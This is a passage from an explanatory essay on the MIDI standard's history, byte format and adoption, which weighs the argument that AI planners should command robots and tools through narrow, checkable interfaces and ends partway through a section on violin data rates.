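# MIDI as a model for command interfaces between AI planners and machines

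## How MIDI works and the argument drawn from it for AI

MIDI, the Musical Instrument Digital Interface, is a 1983 technical standard that lets electronic musical instruments and computers control one another. When a musician presses a key on one company's keyboard, the keyboard can send a three-byte message over a cable to another company's synthesizer, which plays the note. Neither company has to know how the other's product works inside.

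Engineers who connect AI systems to machines have many kinds of equipment to control and no common way to do it, much as instrument makers did around 1980. In a design modeled on MIDI, the AI system would control a robot or a piece of software only through a small set of fixed commands, and another program could check each command before it was carried out. Whether MIDI's success is a good reason to adopt this design depends on what a MIDI message contains and how much it leaves to the instrument that receives it.

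### Planners, actuators and command interfaces

A planner is the AI system that decides what to do and issues commands. An actuator is a device that changes something in the physical world, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm. Software that a planner directs, such as a database or a web browser, is usually called a tool. The command interface is the agreed set of messages a planner may use to direct a tool or machine.

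Two robot systems from September 2026 show the arrangement. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes RoboDawn, whose planner is a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text). The model issues commands from a compact grammar for moving and turning the gripper, rather than setting the angles of the robot's joints. The interface clips each command to at most 20 centimetres of travel or 90 degrees of rotation, and lower-level software then plans the whole motion and runs it until the arm is still. The core commands in *MotorMind* (2026) are move, which takes a direction and a distance; rotate, which takes a direction and an angle; and gripper, which opens or closes the fingers, optionally to a stated width. A controller validates each command, works out the motion and records what the robot did.

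A narrow interface is a command interface with few message types, fixed fields and bounded values. RoboDawn's interface fits this description well. A command is well-formed if it follows the interface's format rules, whatever its effect. For example, an order to move the gripper 15 centimetres to the left is well-formed even if a glass of water is in the way.

### The problem MIDI solved

Suppose musicians own N kinds of controller (keyboards, computers, and sequencers, which store notes and play them back) and M kinds of sound-producing instrument. If every maker uses a private format, connecting every controller to every instrument takes an adapter for each pair, or N×M adapters. If all makers use one format, each product needs only one translator between its own workings and that format, or N+M translators. With two controllers and two instruments, both totals are four, so the common format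 saves nothing. The advantage grows with the number of products. With 10 controllers and 20 instruments, the totals are 200 adapters and 30 translators, and an eleventh controller requires 20 more adapters or one more translator.

By the end of the 1970s, the synthesizer business had grown enough for incompatibility between instruments to become a problem. As more companies made digital synthesizers, incompatible interfaces multiplied, according to the Computer History Museum's *One for All*. Older analogue modules from different makers could also differ in voltage and even polarity, and a small industry made its living modifying them.

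Sequential Circuits, a Californian synthesizer company, had already tried to open up its products. Stanley Jungleib of Sequential described the attempt in a 1982 history, which the MIDI Association's *MIDI History Chapter 6* reprints. Every few milliseconds, the company's Prophet-10 synthesizer sent the complete state of its keyboard to a built-in sequencer, which had to work out which notes had changed. Sequential published the format, hoping outside programmers would build on it. They didn't, apparently because the constant stream of mostly meaningless keyboard data made too much work for them. The company's next design sent information only when something happened, such as a key going down, and MIDI kept that principle.

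The next design was the Universal Synthesizer Interface, which Dave Smith and Chet Wood of Sequential presented to the Audio Engineering Society in the autumn of 1981. Ikutaro Kakehashi, president of the Japanese company Roland, had been looking for a common standard since that June, when he raised the idea with the American synthesizer maker Tom Oberheim, who referred him to Smith. Smith's proposal ran at 19,200 bits per second and did little more than switch notes on and off. Engineers from Roland, Yamaha, Korg and Kawai discussed it with him in Tokyo in October and objected that it was too slow, that its plugs would cause electrical interference, and that it had no way to start, stop or synchronise a recorded sequence. In December they proposed a five-pin connector and an optical isolator to keep out noise, and Tadao Kikumoto of Roland contributed the division into status bytes and data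 bytes that MIDI still uses. Smith and Wood merged the two designs during 1982. The synthesizer pioneer Robert Moog reported at the time that the five companies exchanged drafts until they agreed (Moog (1983), in *MIDI*). They then offered the specification to every manufacturer free of charge. In January 1983, a Sequential Prophet-600 and a Roland Jupiter-6 played together over a MIDI cable at a trade show in Anaheim, though Smith later recalled that nobody had been sure it would work.

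### The bytes

The original *MIDI specification* sets the line speed at 31,250 bits per second, or 32 microseconds per bit. The sender puts a start bit before each eight-bit byte and a stop bit after it, so each byte takes ten bits, or 320 microseconds, to send. A cable can therefore carry 3,125 bytes a second, or a little over a thousand three-byte messages. Some engineers thought this rate was too low from the beginning.

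The leftmost of the eight bits is a flag. A 1 marks a status byte, which identifies the kind of message, and a 0 marks a data byte, which holds a value. This leaves seven bits for the value, enough for the numbers 0 to 127. That is a coarse scale, but the flag lets a receiver tell from any single byte whether a new message has begun. Jungleib credited it with removing a set of checks that the earlier design had needed.

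In most messages the status byte has two halves of four bits each. The first half gives the command type and the second half gives the channel, a number from 1 to 16 that works as an address. All sixteen channels share one cable, and a musician can set one synthesizer to respond to channel 1 and another to channel 2. Programmers write such bytes in hexadecimal, a base-sixteen notation whose digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. One hexadecimal digit stands for exactly four bits, so the first digit of a status byte is the command and the second is the channel. The MIDI Association's *Summary of MIDI 1.0 Messages* lists seven command types that carry a channel number:

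| Status byte in binary | First hex digit | Message | Data bytes that follow | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000nnnn | 8 | Note Off | key, velocity | 262,144 |
| 1001nnnn | 9 | Note On | key, velocity | 262,144 |
| 1010nnnn | A | Polyphonic Key Pressure | key, pressure | 262,144 |
| 1011nnnn | B | Control Change | controller number, value | 262,144 |
| 1100nnnn | C | Program Change | program number | 2,048 |
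| 1101nnnn | D | Channel Pressure | pressure | 2,048 |
| 1110nnnn | E | Pitch Bend | two halves of one 14-bit value | 262,144 |

The letters nnnn stand for the channel. Status bytes beginning with the digit F belong to system messages, which have no channel and mostly deal with timing and synchronisation.

In the message 90 3C 40, the first byte, 90, is 1001 0000 in binary. Its top bit is 1, so it is a status byte. The bits 1001 mean Note On, and 0000 means channel 1, because the binary count starts from zero. The byte 3C is 0011 1100. Its top bit is 0, so it is a data byte, and its value is 3×16+12, or 60, the key number for middle C. The byte 40 is 0100 0000, also a data byte, with the value 64. As the second data byte of a Note On message, it gives the velocity, the speed at which the key went down, on a scale from 1 (softest) to 127 (loudest). The whole message means someone pressed middle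 C on channel 1 at medium speed.

Under the MIDI specification, keyboards without velocity sensors should send a velocity of 64 for every keystroke, so a receiver cannot distinguish a moderate keystroke from one whose speed was not measured.

A MIDI cable carries the bits of each byte in the reverse of their written order. *Chapter Three*, from an online textbook on computer music, draws the byte 90 as a square wave with a start bit of 0, then 0000 1001, then a stop bit of 1. The other two bytes follow in the same way, and the 30 bits take 960 microseconds. Moog compared the process in *Keyboard* magazine in 1983 to a troop of Boy Scouts marching single file through the woods in three patrols of ten. The first patrol reports that key data for channel 1 is coming, the second reports "Middle C" and the third reports "loud".

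To end the note the keyboard sends a second message. It can be a Note Off, 80 3C 40, or a Note On with a velocity of zero, 90 3C 00, which the standard treats as the same thing. The redundancy has a purpose. When several messages in a row have the same status byte, the sender may leave out the repeats, a device known as running status. A C major chord would normally take nine bytes:

90 3C 40, 90 40 40, 90 43 40

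With running status it takes seven:

90 3C 40, 40 40, 43 40

The receiver remembers the last status byte and applies it to each new pair of data bytes. Since a velocity of zero ends a note, the sender can then release all three keys (3C 00, 40 00, 43 00) without sending another status byte. In this stream the byte 40 is sometimes the key E and sometimes a velocity of 64. The receiver can tell which only from the byte's position and the remembered status byte, so a program that joins the stream halfway through cannot interpret the data bytes until the next status byte arrives.

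The specification also defines how a receiver handles incomplete or unusable messages. The receiver waits for all the data bytes before acting. It ignores data bytes that arrive without a valid status byte, and status bytes that are undefined or belong to functions it lacks. As an optional precaution against a broken connection, a sender can transmit a dummy byte called Active Sensing whenever the line would otherwise be quiet for 300 milliseconds. Once a receiver has received this byte, it silences its voices if 300 milliseconds pass with nothing on the line.

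### How many commands there are

Because every field has a fixed size, anyone can count the channel messages. Five of the seven types have a channel and two data bytes, which gives 16×128×128, or 262,144 messages each. The remaining two types have a channel and one data byte, which gives 16×128, or 2,048 each. The total is

5 × 262,144 + 2 × 2,048 = 1,314,816.

This total counts distinct byte patterns. There are fewer distinct effects, because the 2,048 Note On messages with zero velocity duplicate Note Offs and many controller numbers have no agreed function. Some tables list an eighth type, Channel Mode, for commands such as All Notes Off. These commands use the same status byte as Control Change, with controller numbers from 120 to 127, so the total already includes them.

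The total shows what it means to call MIDI's commands finite and inspectable. A computer could send them all down a single cable in about 21 minutes. More usefully, an engineer can write a rule and know exactly which commands it covers. A rule against any Note On above velocity 100 on channel 1 excludes 128 keys times 27 velocities, or 3,456 messages, and a program can apply it by checking three numbers. Requests in ordinary language cannot be listed this way. A musician can usefully ask a colleague to play the next phrase a little more warmly, but nobody could list all the alternatives or write a test that separates the acceptable ones from the rest.

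The count has two limits that matter for any comparison with AI. First, it leaves out system messages. Those of fixed length would add fewer than 17,000 patterns, but System Exclusive messages, whose content each manufacturer may define, can be any length, so a total that included them would be infinite. Second, the count covers only single messages, while music consists of sequences. There are more than 10^61 possible sequences of ten channel messages, too many for anyone to inspect one at a time.

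### What the receiver decides

The message 90 3C 40 identifies a key and a speed. It contains no frequency, no loudness in any physical unit, no duration and no description of a sound. The receiving instrument and its settings determine all of that. As Moog described it, MIDI guarantees that playing middle C on instrument A makes instrument B produce the note it would produce if someone pressed middle C on B's own keyboard. If B has a harpsichord sound loaded and its owner has tuned it a little flat, the result is a slightly flat harpsichord note.

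Receivers may also carry out only some of what they are sent. An instrument that cannot vary its loudness ignores the velocity. A synthesizer with a single voice plays one note at a time, however many keys are down. A drum machine might follow the timing messages and ignore those from the keyboard. As Moog summarized it, instruments respond to the information that applies to them and ignore the rest. Even when a message seems to hold an exact quantity, the receiver may set its scale. A Pitch Bend message carries a 14-bit number, but the receiving instrument's sensitivity setting determines how far that number moves the pitch, so the same bytes can move it a little on one synthesizer and a lot on another.

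The MIDI specification standardized what existing synthesizers already had in common. They all had the same kind of keyboard, so the specification could give every key a number. Their control panels, however, had almost nothing in common. One maker's circuit for shaping a note over time might have four stages and another's two, and filters could differ radically between two models of the same brand. The specification therefore had no codes for such settings, but manufacturers could choose their own, provided they printed them in the manual.

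The sender also gets no report of what the receiver did, an arrangement engineers call open loop control. A synthesizer can send its own notes back along a second cable, but the specification has no message for confirming that it played a note it received. A musician on stage hardly notices this because she can hear the result.

The same division of labour works when the receiver has moving parts. *Mechatronics-Driven Musical Expressivity for Robotic Percussionists* (2020) describes Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba. Its software converts the key number of each MIDI note into a position along the instrument and slides an arm there. It converts the note's velocity into the acceleration and position of the motor that swings the mallet. The engineers entered the bar positions for their particular marimba by hand. Musicians write for Shimon in ordinary music software and don't have to deal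 with its low-level control. The same bytes, 90 3C 40, could therefore play a note on a synthesizer or make a robot strike a marimba bar.

### The argument for AI

No single author seems to have set out the full case for MIDI as a model, so what follows is a reconstruction from parts that circulate separately. Several recent designs share its aim, apparently without taking it from MIDI. Sun's *HACP* (2026), a draft protocol for AI agents and small hardware devices, would let the two work together without either needing to know the other's details. It would sit beneath the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard through which AI systems call software tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the adapter problem as the reason for its Model Hardware Standard (MHS) of August 2026, which replaces custom integrations for each laboratory device with simple commands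 to read and write values. The closest thing to an explicit appeal to MIDI is an undated project pitch on the MIDI Association's *MIDI 2.0 Core Specification for Autonomous Systems* page. It proposes MIDI 2.0, the successor standard of 2020, as a "machine-verifiable" protocol for communication between AI agents, but does not propose using it to command machines.

Put together, the argument runs:

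1. MIDI succeeded. Competing manufacturers adopted it, and their instruments have worked together through it ever since.
2. MIDI succeeded because it is narrow: it has few message types, fixed fields and bounded values, and it requires no knowledge of the receiver's internals.
3. Narrowness also makes commands checkable. A program can determine, before a command runs, whether it is well-formed and whether it belongs to a permitted set.
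4. AI planners and the machines they direct are similar to keyboards and synthesizers in the respects that matter for premises 2 and 3.
5. Therefore AI planners should command tools and machines through narrow interfaces.

The argument starts from MIDI's wide adoption and durability. The music journalist Craig Anderton (*Craig Anderton's Brief History Of MIDI*) finds MIDI on the cheapest home keyboards and the most sophisticated studio equipment, as well as on lighting rigs and smoke machines. Someone could accept all this and still think MIDI represents a violin poorly.

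The second premise is a causal claim. It implies that a wider or more elaborate interface, offered by the same companies at the same time, would have spread less. Anderton's account gives this some support, since he says Smith wanted something so simple, cheap and foolproof that no manufacturer could refuse it. But simplicity, cheapness and narrowness are separate properties. An interface could run over a cheap cable and still allow messages of any kind, for example. The argument holds only if narrowness in particular was a large part of why MIDI spread.

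Checkability, by contrast, follows from the format, as the message count shows, and does not depend on anything that happened in 1983. The idea for AI is to place a gate, a program that accepts or refuses each command before it runs, between the planner and the machine. With MIDI-like commands, the gate can be short enough for a person to read in full, and it can check a command without any information about why the planner sent it. RoboDawn's limits of 20 centimetres and 90 degrees work similarly, but its software reduces an excessive command instead of refusing it.

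A planner and a robot are relevantly similar to a keyboard and a synthesizer if they meet three conditions. There should be many kinds of each, from different makers, because otherwise the adapter problem does not arise. The work should divide at a natural point, with the sender choosing what to do and the receiver working out how, as Shimon's software works out where to slide the arm. And a small vocabulary should cover most of what senders want. Some people in robotics have long worked on the assumption that such a vocabulary exists. NIST, the American standards institute, has developed a robot command language called CRCL, intended mainly for commands that do not depend on the robot's kinematics, or how its joints and links allow it to move. A factory could in principle replace one arm with another and keep the commands. CRCL also includes commands for individual joints, for users who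 want lower-level control.

The word "should" in the last line also assumes, beyond the stated premises, that checking commands is worthwhile, presumably because a command that passes the check is less likely to do harm than an unchecked one. This question hardly came up in music. A receiver discards malformed bytes to keep the instruments working, and the standard does not cover whether a well-formed note is a good idea.

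The argument gives two reasons for narrow interfaces, and either could fail without affecting the other. The first is compatibility. Makers will adopt a narrow standard, which will let planners and machines from different companies work together. This reason rests on the history of MIDI and on the analogy between MIDI and AI interfaces. The second is control, since people can restrict what a planner does by restricting the commands it can send. MIDI illustrates this reason but isn't needed to establish it. Evidence that MIDI spread mainly because it was free would damage the first reason, while evidence that well-formed commands regularly break things would damage the second.

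The conclusion has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, designers should prefer a narrow interface wherever it can do the job and may add other channels where it cannot, much as MIDI does with System Exclusive. In the stronger version, the narrow interface should be the planner's only route to the machine. Only the stronger version lets a gate on that interface inspect every command the planner sends, but it also limits the planner to actions that a small vocabulary can express.

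## Why MIDI spread and how much its narrowness explains

Two products interoperate if each can act usefully on the messages the other sends. They do so without shared internals if each maker needs to know nothing about the other product beyond the agreed messages. MIDI plainly achieved this. Premise 2 of the argument for AI is the stronger claim that MIDI spread because its set of messages was small and fixed. A theorem about layered computer systems gives some reason to expect this, though it concerns a property slightly different from narrowness. Low price, good timing, the backing of a few large makers and the informality of the agreement could also explain why MIDI spread.

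### The hourglass theorem

Computer scientists often picture the internet as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of network at the bottom, and, at the waist, one common layer that every application must use to reach the networks. In MIDI's case, the specification is the waist between the instruments at the bottom and what musicians want to do with them at the top, such as playing two synthesizers from one keyboard.

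Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, treats a specification as a set of promises about how a layer behaves. Specification S1 is weaker than S2 if everything S1 promises follows from what S2 promises. Write pre(S) for everything that could implement S, and post(S) for everything that programmers could build on top of S. The theorem says that if S1 is weaker than S2, then

pre(S1) ⊇ pre(S2) and post(S1) ⊆ post(S2).

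Weakening the common layer never prevents a device from implementing it, and never increases the set of applications it can support. A device that provides all of S2's guarantees also provides those of the weaker S1, so it can implement either. An application that relies only on S1's guarantees will also run on S2, which provides the same guarantees and perhaps more.

Suppose there are four instruments: an organ whose notes are all equally loud, two synthesizers that play louder when the velocity is higher, and a third synthesizer that does this and also reports each note it has played.

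| Specification | Instruments that can implement it | Uses it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A: sound the requested note | 4 | melodies |
| B: A, and follow the velocity | 3 | melodies, accents |
| C: B, and confirm each note | 1 | melodies, accents, detecting missed notes |

Designers therefore have to decide which applications are necessary. Beck calls a specification minimally sufficient for a set of necessary applications if it supports all of them and no strictly weaker specification does. The makers should choose A if only melodies are necessary, but if accents are necessary too, they need B, which excludes the organ.

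MIDI partly avoids the choice between a standard that simple instruments can meet and one that conveys accents. It sends a velocity with each note, but an organ may ignore the velocity and still count as a MIDI instrument. Better instruments can use it to play the accents, though a musician cannot count on every instrument to do so.

Weakness is also different from narrowness. A specification is weak if it demands little of a device, and narrow if it has few message types. An interface with a single message type could still require the receiver to reproduce an exact waveform within a millisecond, which hardly any instrument of 1983 could have done. If all messages were optional, even a device as simple as a doorbell could comply with an interface that had thousands of message types. The theorem supports the claim that an undemanding standard suits more instruments, but it doesn't show that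 having few message types helps.

It also doesn't predict adoption, because it describes which devices could implement a layer, not which ones companies will choose to build. Beck argues that weakness helps a standard spread, along with simplicity and other properties he does not formalize, but he presents this as a tradeoff to weigh, not a theorem.

The theorem even makes MIDI's wide variety of uses harder to explain, because it implies that a weak layer should support fewer uses. Beck addresses the same puzzle in the internet and the Unix operating system. He explains that their designers chose basic operations that each do one job and combine freely. In Unix, for example, the operation that creates a new process just copies the parent's attributes, and separate operations change them. This let ordinary programmers write their own command interpreters, which earlier systems had treated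 as a nearly fixed part of the operating system. MIDI's separate fields for key, velocity and channel are somewhat similar, so its variety of uses may be due more to how its messages combine than to how few there are.

### What the manufacturers wanted

If narrowness drove adoption, the companies that turned MIDI down should have wanted something wider, and some did. When Dave Smith sent a questionnaire to manufacturers before the January 1982 trade show, some replied that a serial link, which sends bits one after another, would be inadequate, and that they wanted a parallel link, which sends many bits at once over many wires. Others thought his proposed speed was already too fast for home computers. Representatives of at least a dozen companies then met in Anaheim. According to the MIDI Association, some wanted expensive, fast connections, others saw no point in a common interface, and the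 meeting ended without agreement. Smith and Chet Wood later sent the first MIDI draft to everyone who had attended, but no other North American company commented.

The five companies that finished MIDI were therefore the ones still interested after the wider negotiation failed. That probably made agreement easier, regardless of MIDI's design.

The narrowest proposal did not win either. The Japanese companies asked for more than Smith's original notes on and off, which were, in Beck's terms, too weak for the applications they considered necessary. In July 1982 they agreed to raise the number of channels from eight to sixteen, because Sequential was planning synthesizers that could play more notes at once.

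Oberheim and Rhodes, which kept their own parallel interfaces in 1983, provide the closest thing to a test of premise 2. Marcus Ryle, Oberheim's chief engineer, told Moog that MIDI could fall many milliseconds behind in complex, fast music. Oberheim kept the whole delay from key to sound down to seven milliseconds, and Ryle said musicians liked how quickly its keyboards responded. MIDI takes 7.7 milliseconds just to transmit eight notes as full three-byte messages. Representatives of both companies considered MIDI fine for undemanding uses. Ryle said Oberheim might add MIDI if demand grew, but would keep the parallel interface too.

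Oberheim sold a faster interface at the same time, and it lost to MIDI. The MIDI Association's *MIDI History Chapter 7* recounts that by June 1984 Oberheim had joined Roland, Yamaha and Sequential in deciding to form a manufacturers' association for MIDI. This is evidence that an interface did not need to be the most capable one to win. But Oberheim's system connected Oberheim's own sequencer, drum machine and synthesizers, while MIDI connected products from several companies. A musician who owned a Yamaha had a reason to prefer MIDI even if Oberheim's interface was better in every technical respect.

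### Price, timing and backing

Moog estimated that a complete MIDI interface added about $25 to the list price of an instrument that already contained a microprocessor. The connectors and cable for RS-232, a standard computer interface of the time, cost a manufacturer about $20 before any circuitry or labour. Low cost also helped determine the form of the messages, which had to be short because a cheap serial cable was slow. If low cost led to both short messages and wide adoption, their occurring together is weak evidence that short messages caused the adoption.

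The low price depended on timing. Many of the larger synthesizers already ran on microprocessors, so a MIDI interface only had to pass on information that was already digital. Home computers also gave musicians something to connect. Sequential's Stanley Jungleib thought their arrival, more than anything else, had forced manufacturers to deal with compatibility. In 1983 the company was demonstrating a $200 home computer that could sequence its synthesizers. The Atari ST followed in 1985 as the first home computer with MIDI built in, according to the magazine Sound On Sound. Anderton says Atari added the ports for practical reasons, at a time when the rival Commodore 64 was selling well, largely because of its sound chip, although many people later credited Atari with great foresight.

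The founding companies could also move quickly because they needed nobody's approval. Jungleib called MIDI an informal agreement with no authority over equipment design. Sequential began shipping the Prophet-600 in December 1982, before any standards body for MIDI existed. Most early MIDI products were existing designs with an interface added, and Roland and Sequential offered upgrade kits for older synthesizers. This counts in favour of an undemanding standard, since a company could hardly have retrofitted one that required new sound circuits.

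MIDI's informality caused problems. In June 1984, *Keyboard* magazine reported incompatibilities that nobody had foreseen when writing the specification. Manufacturers handled pitch bend inconsistently. Some instruments with arpeggiators, which turn a held chord into a run of single notes, sent the keys the player held, while others sent the notes of the run. The keyboard of Yamaha's DX7, one of the most successful early MIDI instruments, went up to a velocity of only 100, so its sounds could become unpleasant when a musician played them from another company's controller. Messages could be well-formed and still mean different things on different instruments. The Japanese companies wrote a detailed explanation, which appeared in English in 1985. The specification grew from 14 pages in August 1983 to 58 in the 1995 edition, plus appendices and tables.

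Harmony Central's *Ikutaro Kakehashi* gives a more flattering account of the makers' motives. It recalls a journalist who refused to believe that MIDI had no rivals, and it credits competitors such as Yamaha and Roland with being willing to put musicians' needs first. The journalist had a point, since Fender and Oberheim were both showing competing interfaces in June 1983. The founders also cared about business, and the MIDI Association's own history says Japan viewed MIDI as a business strategy. The Japanese MIDI committee included end users at first but dropped the idea within a year, and it advised American and European manufacturers to form an association separate from users as well.

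The committee also wanted the Japanese and international organizations to agree on any change to the specification, which favoured stability over improvement. In May 1984, 219 people met at a conference in San Francisco to discuss MIDI software, and they gave much thought to getting round the standard's limitations. Many of them felt the manufacturers were ignoring them. The companies that controlled MIDI were already selling products that used it, and many of the people who wanted more from the standard had no say in it.

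### System Exclusive and General MIDI

MIDI's founders had no common way to describe the settings that make up a sound, which musicians call a patch, so they used System Exclusive messages. Each message begins with the status byte F0 and a code that identifies the manufacturer, and it normally ends with the status byte F7. The manufacturer decides what goes in between. Receivers from other companies can recognize the code as foreign and skip the message.

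The obvious objection is that this gives up on standardization where instruments differ most. Luke and Ludovico (2024), in *MIDI 1.5, So to Speak*, describe the result as many incompatible and often badly designed schemes for transferring patches. A program that edits sounds may need separate code for every synthesizer it supports, and a rival editor has to duplicate that work. The N×M adapter problem that MIDI solved for notes therefore remains for patches. Manufacturers used to publish their formats proudly, but Luke and Ludovico say a number of them now treat these as trade secrets or have moved to private protocols over USB.

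System Exclusive let companies adopt MIDI without giving up their own features. Jungleib pointed out that a sound could not move directly between different models, because their designs differed. A single format for the contents of a patch would have forced makers either to build similar synthesizers or to leave out whatever made theirs distinctive. This is a fairly convincing reason to keep the contents private, but a weaker reason to keep the transfer procedures private. Luke and Ludovico propose common commands for requesting, sending and storing a patch, while leaving the settings to each maker. MIDI's founders could have agreed on something similar in 1983.

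It is harder to say whether System Exclusive persuaded any company to join. The Prophet-600 manual of December 1982 already listed manufacturer codes for all five founders, so System Exclusive was part of the agreement from the start. Oberheim and Rhodes were offered the same freedom but held back, mainly because of concerns about speed.

Makers later agreed on some of what they had left open. A Program Change message selects one of 128 sounds by number. Originally each instrument had its own list, so the number that selected a violin on one synthesizer might select a drum on another. In 1991 a further standard, General MIDI, fixed the list. Program 1 is an acoustic grand piano and program 41 is a violin, though each maker still decides how its violin sounds. A composer could now distribute a piece as a file of MIDI messages and expect roughly the right instruments to play it. This illustrates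 Beck's tradeoff, since the stronger specification supported a new use but fewer instruments could meet it. Instruments that did not meet it were still MIDI instruments, because General MIDI was optional.

### The slow arrival of MIDI 2.0

The MIDI Association published MIDI 2.0 in February 2020. According to Microsoft's *Making music with MIDI just got a real boost in Windows 11* (2026), the new standard lets devices communicate in both directions, discover each other and describe what they can do. It also removes the 0–127 limit on values and lets a sender shape each note separately. Part of this idea dates to 1984, when Ralph Phraner, a software consultant, suggested to *Keyboard* that the most capable device in a chain could check whether the others could handle a higher speed, and drop back to 31,250 bits per second if any could not.

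Adoption of MIDI 2.0 has been slow. The MIDI Association revised the specification in 2022 and 2023, partly to improve discovery and the fallback to MIDI 1.0. Luke and Ludovico wrote in 2024 that almost no hardware used the new standard, and that some major manufacturers had privately shown little enthusiasm. Microsoft announced general availability of MIDI 2.0 support in Windows 11 only on 17 February 2026, six years after the standard was first published, and named compatible instruments from Yamaha, Roland, Waldorf and Studiologic.

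Luke and Ludovico suspect that MIDI 2.0 has spread more slowly than the original MIDI mainly because it is large and complex. Its specification fills six documents and 349 pages, 183 of which cover how devices query each other's capabilities. Others have blamed the COVID pandemic and the time it takes to write drivers. If Luke and Ludovico are right, MIDI 2.0 is good evidence for premise 2, since it comes from the same industry as the original but has a wider interface and spread more slowly.

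The comparison is unfair, though, because MIDI 1.0 arrived when most instruments had no common interface. MIDI 2.0's potential users already own working MIDI equipment, and many of them would gain only modestly by switching. Windows now translates between the versions, so old music software can use the new instruments at reduced resolution. This protects users but gives them less reason to switch. MIDI 2.0 might have spread slowly even if its specification had been only 14 pages long.

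Luke and Ludovico themselves suggest seeing how far MIDI 1.0 can be extended. They present their "MIDI 1.5", a set of six additions that old devices should be able to ignore, as a strawman and not a finished proposal. One addition uses F5, a status byte the standard left undefined, to select one of 128 groups of 16 channels, which gives 2,048 channels in all. This relies on the original rule that receivers ignore status bytes they do not recognize. The MIDI 2.0 committee considered using the spare bytes but decided against it, partly because some existing interfaces and drivers malfunction when they receive one. Luke and Ludovico consider this a poor reason for a new protocol, because a new protocol requires makers to redesign all such products instead of repairing some.

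### Lock-in

The computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier takes a darker view of MIDI's long life. His book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) uses MIDI as an example of lock-in, in which an early design becomes too hard to replace because so much else depends on it. MIDI began as a convenient way to represent notes on a keyboard. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, it became the standard way to represent music in software because it was available and easy to build on, not because it was the best. Brettworks' *Jaron Lanier on Technology* (2010) adds that, for Lanier, habitually working with MIDI makes it hard even to imagine alternatives.

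Companies in Japan and California negotiated MIDI for two years, which seems inconsistent with the newspaper's description of it as "casually designed". The rest of the argument has better support. New Music USA's *What to Ware?* points out that the format suits notes in equal temperament, the standard tuning of keyboards, and handles complex, continuous changes of sound badly. Those priorities made sense for the keyboard makers who set them, and all other users of MIDI inherited them.

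A smaller case shows how even an acknowledged mistake can persist. When 128 steps are too few, a sender can split a controller's value into a coarse part and a fine part and send them in separate messages. The receiver multiplies the coarse part by 128 and adds the fine part. Under the original rules, it also resets the fine part to zero whenever a new coarse part arrives. If a musician turns a control down slightly, from 1034 (8×128+10) to 1016 (7×128+120), the receiver's value drops to 896 (7×128), far below either setting, until the fine message arrives. Luke and Ludovico call the rule a mistake that later parts of the standard needlessly copied. Some manufacturers have abandoned it, so makers of controllers and music software must now support two conventions. A proper repair would break compatibility with MIDI 1.0.

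Anderton more cheerfully attributes MIDI's survival to the fact that music still has notes, tempo and dynamics, so the messages still fit. Both accounts can be partly true. Open Sound Control, a more flexible protocol that uses readable names instead of fixed numbers, has been available since 1997 but has not displaced MIDI. Most musicians may be satisfied with MIDI, or too much of their equipment may support nothing else. Either way, MIDI's survival since the 1990s adds little to the case for narrowness, because a large installed base would have protected a wider standard as well. The useful evidence about narrowness comes from MIDI's first few years, when makers still had a choice.

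### Narrowness as one cause among several

To show that MIDI spread because it was narrow, we would want to compare a narrow interface with a wide one that had similar cost, timing and backing, but the history contains no such pair.

| Interface | What it carried | Who backed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential's Prophet-10 format | the whole keyboard's state, every few milliseconds | one company, which published it | outside programmers did not take it up |
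| Universal Synthesizer Interface, 1981 | little more than notes on and off | one company, as a proposal | other makers asked for more |
| Oberheim's parallel interface | more data at higher speed | one company, for its own products | Oberheim helped found the MIDI makers' association |
| MIDI 1.0 | seven channel message types, timing, and System Exclusive | five companies | became the common standard |
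| MIDI 2.0 | more message types, finer values, two-way queries | an established industry association | took six years to reach general availability in Windows |

Every interface in the table that failed to spread was backed by a single company. The interface that spread fastest had five companies behind it and no established standard to displace. On this evidence, the coalition explains at least as much of the spread as the design does, and a sceptic could reasonably give the coalition most of the credit.

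Still, the design probably helped the coalition form and grow. MIDI required little of each instrument, so it was cheap to add, suited products already on the market and let rivals keep their own sounds. A more accurate version of Premise 2 would be that MIDI spread because it required little, cost little and had several large makers behind it at the right moment. Having few message types and fixed fields helped keep the requirements and the cost low in 1983, when processors were slow and cables were the bottleneck. Designers with faster hardware may be able to keep both low in other ways.

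The revised premise also doesn't support the stronger version of the argument, in which the narrow interface is the planner's only route to the machine. The makers who adopted MIDI never accepted that restriction for their own instruments, since they had System Exclusive from the start.

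## What is lost when continuous action becomes separate commands

A piano hammer breaks contact with its key just before it hits the string, so a pianist can do little to change a note once it has begun. A MIDI message with the key number and the speed of the stroke therefore captures most of what she did. A similar message would capture far less of a violinist's playing, because a violinist keeps shaping a note with the bow and the finger on the string for as long as it sounds.

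Closing a robot's gripper around a box is fairly similar to striking a piano key, while folding a cloth or pushing a plug into a socket takes continuous adjustment. How much a planner loses by sending separate commands depends on the job and on how much the machine can handle on its own.

### Events and samples

A device that reports events sends a message only when something happens. A sampling device measures a changing quantity repeatedly, usually at equal intervals, and sends every measurement. MIDI reports events, whereas Sequential's Prophet-10 sampled its keyboard.

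According to the sampling theorem, a receiver can in principle reconstruct a movement exactly if the sender measures it at more than twice its highest frequency. A finger rocking smoothly ten times a second therefore needs more than 20 measurements a second. Jerkier movements contain higher frequencies and need more.

In *The tragedy of MIDI*, the computer scientist Ken Perlin estimates that a violinist can make hundreds of subtle changes to the sound every second, and complains that MIDI has no way to capture them accurately. This is slightly too harsh, because a controller can imitate sampling by sending one Pitch Bend message after another. But these messages share the cable with other messages, so they leave at uneven intervals. In *The Dysfunctions of MIDI*, the computer music researcher F. Richard Moore (1988) compared the effect to recording on a tape that runs at an unsteady speed.

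### A violin on a MIDI cable

Moore tried to estimate how much information a performer produces. His best-known example is a violin note at 1,000 hertz with a wide, fast vibrato. The pitch swings 6 percent to either side ten times a second, so each sweep from bottom to top covers 120 hertz in 50 milliseconds. He wanted a new reading whenever the pitch moved by 1 hertz, which gives

120 readings ÷ 0.05 seconds = 2,400 readings a second.

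The violin's range reaches about 4,000 hertz, and it takes 12 bits to distinguish 4,000 values, so the stream needs

2,400 × 12 = 28,800 bits a second.

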